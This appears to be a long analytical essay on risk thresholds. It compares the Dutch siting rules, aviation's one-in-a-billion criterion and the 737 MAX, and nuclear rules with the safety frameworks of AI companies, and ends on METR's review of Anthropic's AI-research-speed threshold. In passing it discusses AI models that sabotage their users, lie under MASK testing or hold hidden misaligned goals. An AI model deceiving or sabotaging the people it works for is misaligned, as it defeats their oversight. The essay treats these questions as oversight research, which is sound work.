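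### The Dutch limit and the Dutch guide value

Many chemical sites in the Netherlands are close to homes. In the late 1980s the government decided that such a site should add no more than 1% to the yearly risk of death for children aged about 10 to 14, the age group least likely to die. Their risk was roughly 1 in 10,000, which gave a limit of 1 in a million. After a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000 and killed 23 people, the government made the limit legally binding in a 2004 decree. Local authorities may not allow new homes, schools or hospitals where the calculated risk from a site is above the limit. The calculation assumes that someone stands at the spot all year without protection, so the time residents spend elsewhere does not reduce the calculated risk.

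This limit is the same however many people live at the spot. A risk of one in a million is allowed for a tower block as well as for a single farmhouse, even though an accident that hit the tower block would be a national disaster. The Dutch therefore added a guide value for group risk. For any *N* of ten or more, the yearly chance of an accident that kills *N* or more people should stay below 0.001 divided by *N*².

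| Deaths (*N* or more) | Guide value per year | Guide value × *N* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

Because the formula squares *N*, an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare, and the last column falls by a factor of ten at each step. If deaths simply added up, the deadlier accident would have to be only ten times as rare. This is a strong moral position about catastrophes. The American advisory committee of 1980 proposed a much milder one, raising early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 100 people would count as about 251 deaths. Britain's HSE set a limit at a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 5,000. The Dutch guide value for 50 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter.

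But the guide value does not bind anyone. Suppose a council wants to allow flats near a gas depot, just outside the one-in-a-million contour, and consultants calculate a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million that an accident would kill at least 100 people. The council may still approve the flats, even though that is five times the guide value. Under the 2004 decree, a council had to justify the group risk in writing, even when it was below the guide value. The justification had to cover how many people the plan would expose, what alternatives and safety measures the council had considered, whether emergency services could contain an accident, and whether residents could escape. The council also had to let the regional emergency services comment, and residents could challenge its reasons in court.

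Councillors could paste in a consultant's paragraphs, as Power's work on auditing would lead us to expect. But they would still be identifiable elected officials who had written down their reasons before the accident, which is roughly what Thompson wanted when he proposed assigning responsibility in advance. A new planning law replaced the decree in January 2024. It keeps the one-in-a-million limit but relies less on the calculated curve for group risk. Instead, it mainly uses mapped zones around each site, where authorities have to consider fire, explosion and toxic gas.

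### One in a billion, and the 737 MAX

In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so a new aircraft should have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that about 100 different faults could destroy an aircraft, a number that is arbitrary according to European guidance, and allowed each fault a hundredth of the total rate.

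The limit applies only to faults that an analyst has classed as "catastrophic". A "major" fault, which adds to the pilots' workload and reduces the margin of safety, may occur once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. In a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, that allows 100 major faults a year but only one catastrophic fault a century. If one crew in a hundred fails to handle a major fault and crashes, the fleet has a crash every year even though every fault meets its limit.

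Boeing relied on pilots in this way when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. That classification allowed the software to act on a single sensor, which would not have been allowed for a catastrophic fault. Boeing did not test how crews would cope when a broken sensor also set off several other alarms. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. After that test, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far at low speed, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided on pilot training did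 not know.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated its flight-control software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after the same kind of malfunction. The two crashes killed 346 people.

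The decisive judgement was about how quickly frightened pilots react. It entered the analysis as a classification before anyone compared a probability with the one-in-a-billion limit, so nobody had to raise the limit or break it openly. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing's annual meeting in April 2019, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, defended the company by saying that it had followed its usual design and certification steps. Hood would call this a policy strategy for avoiding blame.

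The defence did not protect Boeing as a firm. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Among individuals, Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019, and in 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a civil charge of misleading investors, without admitting it. Prosecutors tried only one person, a former chief technical pilot whose lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In their agreement with Boeing, prosecutors stated that senior managers had not facilitated the misconduct. They later accused Boeing of breaching that agreement but reached another settlement, and a judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025.

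Analysts, managers, test pilots and FAA staff had each played a part in this. A descriptive rule without a number, such as "a catastrophic fault must be extremely unlikely", would have left the same gap, because Boeing would still have classed the fault as major. The number may have made the gap harder to notice, since a calculation to the ninth decimal place looks complete. The forums that held Boeing to account could do so because two aircraft had crashed, investigators had the flight recorders, and Congress could demand internal documents.

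### What a company owes below the limit

These regimes give quite different answers to a company whose estimate comes in just under the number.

| Regime | Who must justify the risk that remains |
|---|---|
| American nuclear goals | Nobody routinely; the regulator must justify asking for more |
| British ALARP | The operator, until the risk is negligible or the next precaution costs grossly too much |
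| Dutch group risk | The public authority that permits the site or the homes near it |
| Aviation criterion | The manufacturer must defend its analysis, but need not make an adequately rare fault rarer |

The NRC is now considering a further move towards treating compliance with a numeric limit as enough. American users of radioactive material have had to stay within a maximum dose and also keep exposures below it "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty similar to ALARP. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the agency proposed in July 2026 to remove the second duty and keep the dose limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, complained that designers face "a moving target" because people may differ greatly on what is reasonable. The NRC also concluded that the duty can add cost and complexity without a measurable gain in safety.

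Nieh has a point about accountability. If nobody can tell what a duty requires, an inspector can find fault with anyone, and a company can claim to have complied with almost anything. With a fixed limit, both sides at least know what counts as a breach. But the dose limits rest on a model in which any amount of radiation adds some risk, so a worker just below the limit has nearly the same chance of cancer as one just above it. If a cheap screen would halve the dose, somebody should have to explain why it is missing. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports the NRC's reply that the limits lie well below the levels associated with health effects. The proposal would also require stricter precautions as doses approach the limits, so some duty would remain even for doses just below them.

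The clause "no release if measured uplift exceeds 2" works like a radiation dose limit without a duty to reduce exposure further below it. A British inspector would ask why a company releasing at 1.9 had not added a filter that would cut uplift to 1.4 but delay release by a week. The company could keep its limit of 2 and also publish which precautions it had rejected and why. Those judgements would apply only below the limit, so they could not excuse a result above it.

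### Failure data and a regulator

AI companies can object that they largely lack two things these industries have. The first is a record of failures. Aviation regulators could start from a rate of one serious accident per million flight-hours, and nuclear engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI because the technology changes so fast. The second is a regulator with the power to reject the analysis, demand another and close the plant. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but AI companies have mostly set their own. Proposals to apply these industries' criteria to AI must address both gaps.

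The usual reply to the first point is that nuclear criteria also came before most of the evidence. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a criterion based on how often a reactor might release a given amount of radioactive iodine. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that each reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident per year. Both proposals came before the first workable method of estimating such chances, which the NRC history dates to 1975, and before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

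This shows that a regulator can choose how much risk to tolerate before anyone can measure it well, which is reasonable because tolerance is a moral and political question. It gives much less support for releasing a model because the company's risk estimate is below the limit. The NRC had far better data in 1990 than AI companies have now, and it still refused to license reactors on risk estimates alone. Engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts they had tested thousands of times, but nobody has comparable data on terrorists.

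The NRC's 1983 policy left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because there was no basis for measuring those risks. Many AI thresholds concern the same kind of risk, deliberate misuse by hostile people. Instead of setting a number for sabotage, the NRC describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons, skills and possible help from insiders, and regularly sends a mock attack force to test the guards. If the guards lose, the plant's owner has to fix the weakness, however likely or unlikely a real attack is thought to be.

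## What numbers the AI companies' frameworks contain

AI companies mostly describe a danger in words and promise protection against it, as the NRC does for sabotage. Their frameworks contain few numbers. Some cap a score on a test, some define how much harm counts as severe, and others specify how fast or how cheaply AI must do research before a threshold applies. None of the best-known numbers limits the probability of a catastrophe, and the companies rarely explain why they chose one figure over another.

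### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has two thresholds for weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new weapon. Footnotes add that the weapon should be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19, that the team might have millions of dollars, and that the world has perhaps hundreds of such experts. These quantities make the scenario easier to picture, but an evaluator still has to decide how much help is "significant".

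A third threshold covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the work of the people relying on them, and a fourth covers automated research. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, and admits that they may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

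OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical level for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and it must stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. A model reaches High for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical for cyberattacks if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help.

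Such wording can still have an effect. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. But OpenAI decided how many systems count as "many", and a company that wanted to avoid the announcement could have argued for a higher number. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework, still in preparation, for documenting the safety of training runs.

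Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, and since April 2026 it has also included lower Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the lower levels apply when risks become significant but are not yet critical. In the same update, the company raised its defences against misuse to "Security Level 2+". The 2 is a rank on a scale from the research organisation RAND, not a measurement, so Level 4 is not twice as secure as Level 2. Google DeepMind (2025) also promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but this phrase doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Meta's 2025 framework likewise used a descriptive test, based on whether a model would uniquely enable somebody to carry out a catastrophic scenario.

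### xAI's limits on test scores

In 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, adopted two limits that look much more like the uplift clause. It would release a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" (requests it should refuse) and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK. MASK is a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

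Anyone with the test results can check whether xAI kept to these limits, but they are a poor measure of danger. If a user rephrases a forbidden request twenty times and each attempt has a 1-in-20 chance of working, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Every answer also counts equally toward the rate, whether it repeats a textbook or supplies the one step that an attacker was missing. A model that lies in 49% of the MASK tests would pass.

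*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls both limits near-meaningless. It also discusses Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, whose MASK results xAI described as no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. The post objects that the limit, as written, had no exception for programming tools. Even a poorly chosen number thus gave critics something definite to object to, whereas with a verbal threshold such as "acceptably honest", xAI could have made the same argument without contradicting its own policy.

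xAI (2025) later issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, written to comply with Californian law, and xAI (2026) updated it in June 2026.

### How much harm counts as severe

By the definition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says a high bar directs attention to the worst risks. That explains why the figure is large, but it would justify a threshold of tens of thousands of deaths just as well.

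The other definition is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law. This definition covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The figures follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so people who disagree with them can raise their objections with elected legislators. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

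The definitions also imply different exchange rates between people and money. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's definition equates one death or grave injury with $100 million of damage. The legal definition equates one death with $20 million. Probably nobody at OpenAI meant to value people this way, but Espeland and Stevens would point out that listing deaths and dollars as alternative thresholds does so anyway.

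More importantly, both definitions give a severity without a probability. A company that tolerated a 1-in-100 yearly chance of 2,000 deaths could adopt the same definition as one that tolerated a 1-in-a-million chance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses probability only in words, requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions test scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but it does not give those scores where it describes them. The final finding also rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI says it writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Dutch councils had to write a similar justification for group risk, although residents could challenge those reasons in court.

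### Speed and cost

The remaining numbers concern AI that does AI research. OpenAI rates self-improvement Critical if models make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks rather than twenty, and keep this up for several months. OpenAI's reason is that such progress could be too fast for it to oversee new models, though a threefold acceleration could presumably be too fast as well.

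Anthropic has two alternative tests. The first is whether AI progress is going twice as fast as it otherwise would. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this test. The second is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $2 billion a year, the test is presumably met once models could do all their work for less than $10 billion a year.

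Anthropic gives no reason for the 5 where it introduces it. The number adds precision to the easiest part of the test, and its exact value probably doesn't matter much. If the cost of a given ability falls tenfold each year, changing the 5 to a 10 would bring the threshold forward by less than four months. The judgment of whether a model can "fully substitute" for a research department could easily move the threshold by years, since people can argue indefinitely about the last few tasks that only humans do well.

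| Number | What it measures | Who chose it, and the reason given |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (2025): under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Test score | xAI, with no documented process for setting its risk tolerance |
| xAI (2025): under 1 in 2 dishonest answers on MASK | Test score | The same |
| OpenAI: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Amount of harm | OpenAI, to focus attention on the worst risks |
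| OpenAI: over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Amount of harm | California's legislature; OpenAI uses it to comply |
| OpenAI: progress in a fifth of the time | Rate of progress | OpenAI, because fast progress could outrun oversight |
| Anthropic: progress at twice the rate | Rate of progress | Anthropic, with no reason beside the figure |
| Anthropic: within a factor of 5 of human cost | Cost | Anthropic, with no reason beside the figure |

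Outsiders can trace some of these choices to a group of people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the harm scenarios behind each threshold. A journalist or legislator would therefore know whom to ask about the two fives, but would have no published derivation to ask about.

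### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, examined twelve companies' frameworks much more systematically. They graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores, each with the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute its grade criterion by criterion.

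Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice they had found anywhere for every criterion. The answer was 51%, but it varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
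| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting a tolerance and measuring against it | 17% | 28% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no condition that anyone could check. A company that combined its competitors' best work on analysis would still score only 28% in that area.

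By contrast, most of the governance measures the researchers wanted already existed at one company or another. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, since only Anthropic documented anything similar, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company can appoint an executive, give auditors access or state who can veto a launch without a reliable estimate of the risk from terrorists. Weak science is therefore a much better reason for leaving out numbers than for not naming who is responsible.

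The grades have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They graded documents rather than conduct, gave credit for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality, and had to use their own judgement in scoring. They also took their criteria from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos co-wrote both papers. That proposal calls for explicit tolerances, so a company that considers them a mistake was bound to lose marks. Several frameworks have also changed since the grading. Anthropic, for example, replaced most of its policy in February 2026.

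### The case for stating a tolerated risk

Campos and colleagues, as summarised by Stelling and colleagues, propose that each company state how much risk it tolerates, as a probability and a severity. They reason that every company tolerates some risk and that its choice of safeguards implies how much, but outsiders can't easily work out the amount if the company doesn't state it. The company would then derive two kinds of indicator from its stated tolerance. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as uplift. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that safeguards work, such as the share of attackers they stop. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching one, and if it can't, the company pauses.

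Koessler and colleagues also describe several practical advantages of a limit on risk. It addresses what the public worries about, which is deaths and damage rather than test scores. A common limit would also let a company compare dangers and decide where to assign its next safety engineer. With separate verbal thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, the company may unknowingly accept a hundred times as much danger from one as from the other. A limit on risk also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so a company can replace a clumsy filter with something better without rewriting its policy.

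Numbers would also make risk assessments easier to interpret. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by the company is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Such misalignment means roughly that a model has bad goals in most situations. A reader who takes the two phrases to mean 1 in 20 and 60% would conclude that the chance of unmitigated catastrophe is at most 2%. Another reader could accept the same argument but take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000, and would get at most 1 in 2,500, which is 50 times lower.

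### From a tolerated risk to a capability limit

The clause with an uplift limit of 2 rested on a short calculation of the kind that Koessler and colleagues recommend. A longer one, also invented, allows for safeguards and shows how much each input matters. A company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. It then estimates that:

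- five groups attempt such an attack each year;
- each group has a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding without the model;
- one group in ten gets useful help from the model in spite of its safeguards.

If the model multiplies the chance of success by *u* for the groups it helps, the added yearly risk is approximately

5 × 1/10 × 1/10,000 × (*u* − 1) = (*u* − 1)/20,000.

This stays within 1 in 10,000 as long as *u* is no more than 3, so 3 is the limit on uplift.

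Evaluators cannot measure *u* on real terrorists, but they can ask novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the work, and assume that the model helps about as much with the real work. This gives a capability threshold that a laboratory could test. If 10% of novices succeed with only the internet, the company must hold the model back when more than 30% succeed with the model.

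But the company may be wrong about how many groups there are. With 50 groups a year instead of five, the limit on uplift falls from 3 to 1.2, and the pass mark in the trial falls from 30% to 12%. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing 30% from 10% takes about 60 novices with the model and 60 without, but distinguishing 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 of each, more than any company is likely to recruit. With one group every two years, the limit on uplift rises to 21 and the pass mark to 210%, which no model can exceed. So the same tolerance can produce a practical threshold, one that is almost impossible to test, or one that can never stop a release, depending on the number of groups, which hardly anyone outside an intelligence agency can estimate.

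Each of the other inputs has a similar effect:

| Input | Value | Limit on uplift if the input is ten times higher | Who could sign for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated added risk per year | 1 in 10,000 | 21 | A regulator or, without one, the company's board |
| Groups that attempt an attack each year | 5 | 1.2 | A government counter-terrorism agency |
| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | Biosecurity experts from outside the company |
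| Share of groups that get past the safeguards | 1 in 10 | 1.2 | The company's head of safeguards, after an outside test |

Someone else would have to sign off on the laboratory task, because a task that is too easy or too unlike the real work could hide most of the uplift.

A capability limit can't stay fixed for long because it depends on the safeguards row. If someone publishes a reliable way around the company's filters, the share of groups that get help could rise from one in ten to nearly all of them, and a model that had been acceptable would be far over the limit. Conversely, a company whose model has an uplift of 11 could still stay within its tolerance by letting only 1 group in 50 through. Campos and colleagues propose pairing capability levels with safeguard levels in this way. A refusal rate like xAI's 1 in 20 shouldn't be used as the share of groups that get through, because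 attackers can ask more than once.

The tolerated risk is a moral judgement and the other inputs are factual estimates, but changing either can have the same effect on the limit. If the company accepted the figure of 50 groups but found the resulting limit of 1.2 inconvenient, it could get back to 3 by raising its tolerance to 1 in 1,000, openly accepting ten times as much danger. Or it could commission a study that concludes there are only five groups. The published limit would be 3 in both cases, but the study would attract much less attention.

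A company could prevent this by setting its risk tolerance first, publishing every input, and not letting the people who want the launch estimate the number of attackers. Some estimates would need to stay secret, but a government agency could confirm that it had supplied them. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Thompson's demand for named people would then apply to an official as well as an executive.

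### The case against

The most common objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough. If each of the three factual inputs could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. A company that believed it was adding 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk might be adding anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but even a much smaller error would make a limit of exactly 3 hard to justify. Critics call this false precision, and they worry that executives and journalists will forget that the 3 is based on guesses.

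I̶t is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from this.

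## Measuring against the line: Anthropic's research-speed threshold in 2026

A company should be able to measure how fast its own models are improving, since it has the models, the test scores and the people who built them, whereas it can only guess how many groups will attempt a biological attack. During 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled its rate of progress, a threshold in its policy. In August it told the public that this had not happened yet, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold. METR, which had seen figures that Anthropic kept private, calculated from them that one ratio stood at 1.97 in July. The episode is the fullest public record so far of a company judging whether it has crossed its own threshold.

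### What has to double

Anthropic worries that if AI speeds up AI research, every other danger in its Responsible Scaling Policy could arrive very quickly. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic considers the doubling test met when all of the following hold:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That pace is also twice the fastest it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
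- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

"Double the rate" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Anthropic gives the example of a company that, in an ordinary year, trains with 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these gains are worth 9 times as much computing power. Two such years are worth 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, so a company progressing at double the rate would gain a factor of 81 in one year, not 2 × 9 = 18.

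Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the difference is so large. In Anthropic's example, computing power would still grow only threefold in the year, because faster research does not make chips arrive sooner. Algorithms would therefore have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three years of improvement in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working three times as fast would not triple the pace of discovery. In Cotra's simple economic model, where labour and experiments matter about equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become nine times as productive to triple it.

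By the same arithmetic, researchers who became only twice as productive would improve algorithms about 1.4 times as fast and raise the overall rate of progress by about 20%. Cotra's own estimate of the productivity gain needed today is very roughly tenfold, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by the summer if it had written "twice as productive" into its policy. It announced that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The policy's actual threshold is harder to reach but more sensible, because the danger comes from what models can do rather than how busy researchers are.

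### From a staff survey to a ratio

A model met Anthropic's earlier threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it acknowledged that ruling this out had become a subjective judgement. The model did so well on the automated tests that they could no longer rule it out, so the company relied on a survey of its own staff. Anthropic then published a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of what its models might do, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

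In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that METR thought unhelpful, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. A more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

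METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. It also expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report, so the review had some effect. But METR could show only that the argument was weak. Nobody could cite a figure to show that the model had crossed the threshold, because the threshold described a job and did not set a number.

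### "Less than a factor of 2"

The August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. By then, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the leading indicators, as Zinner quotes the report, pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had first sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

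Anthropic also gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the company as less certain there. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added a sentence that was not in the public version, saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. At that pace, a year brings as much progress as 719 days at the old rate, 11 days short of the 730 the threshold requires. In the policy's own example, the factor would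 be 76 instead of 81.

Nobody can measure the progress of AI to within 11 days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and this is clearly right, since "less than two" is equally true of 1.97 and 1.1. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in late September Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5, which is also true of 1.97, in the system card (the safety and testing document that comes with a model) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who had read both documents could have worked out a range of 1.5 to 2, but not that Anthropic's own best guess in July had been close to 2.

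METR did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also calls the threshold an early warning. Crossing it would have warranted stronger precautions, but would not have meant that the models were about to cause a catastrophe. METR therefore objected to how Anthropic had described a close judgement, not to Anthropic's view of how dangerous the models were.

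Under the policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if it has concluded that its models crossed this threshold and has also heavily redacted the public version. Because Anthropic placed itself below 2, the requirement did not apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to oversee its mission, can ask for a review anyway, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. METR got to check the 1.97 figure because Anthropic chose to let it. A company that wanted to hide a close call could have judged itself just under the line and avoided the review requirement.

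### Where the 1.9 comes from

METR's check of the August report was part of a larger study. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's records and interviewed about fifteen employees, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

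The measurable part of this depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is read loosely as a range of likely values, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is between 40% and 55%, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution, so a verdict of either "below 2" or "above 2" would have a close to even chance of being wrong.

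As Brinsa notes, even this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and how to analyse them, and those choices can move the answer further than the interval does:

| Choice | Progress relative to the old rate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 | Anthropic, in a system card |
| Include them | 1.9 | METR, with Anthropic's data |
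| Include other developers' models as well | 1.4 | METR |
| Try other analysis choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR |
| Weigh the scores together with interviews and confidential evidence | About 2 | Most of METR's team |
| Count the progress expected from future models | At least 2 | Anthropic |

The unreleased models raise the estimate because they are the most recent and among the strongest. Mowshowitz observes that someone who sees only the public models could explain the record as a single jump in spring 2026, followed by progress at the usual rate. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. Only Anthropic can supply the scores for those models, so outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate that comes closest to the threshold.

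Bot Mutiny's summary offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the true acceleration smaller than it appeared. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing them with other companies' models distorts the result and 1.9 would still be roughly correct. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses, whose estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, fit the data about equally well, so better statistics might not settle the matter.

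The baseline matters just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since. The ratio is 1.9. If the earlier rate was instead 9.5, the ratio is 2 and Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic had seen without much help from AI, and a company's fastest stretch is at least as fast as its average. If scores once rose by 12 points a year over three generations of models, the ratio falls to about 1.6. This matters in practice because Anthropic seems to have had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

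The policy's wording is also hard to apply when more than one thing is speeding up progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that hiring and other changes account for the rest. If a company is progressing at twice its old rate, that split means AI adds 0.8 times the old rate and the other changes add 0.2. Without AI, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI has multiplied its progress by only 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

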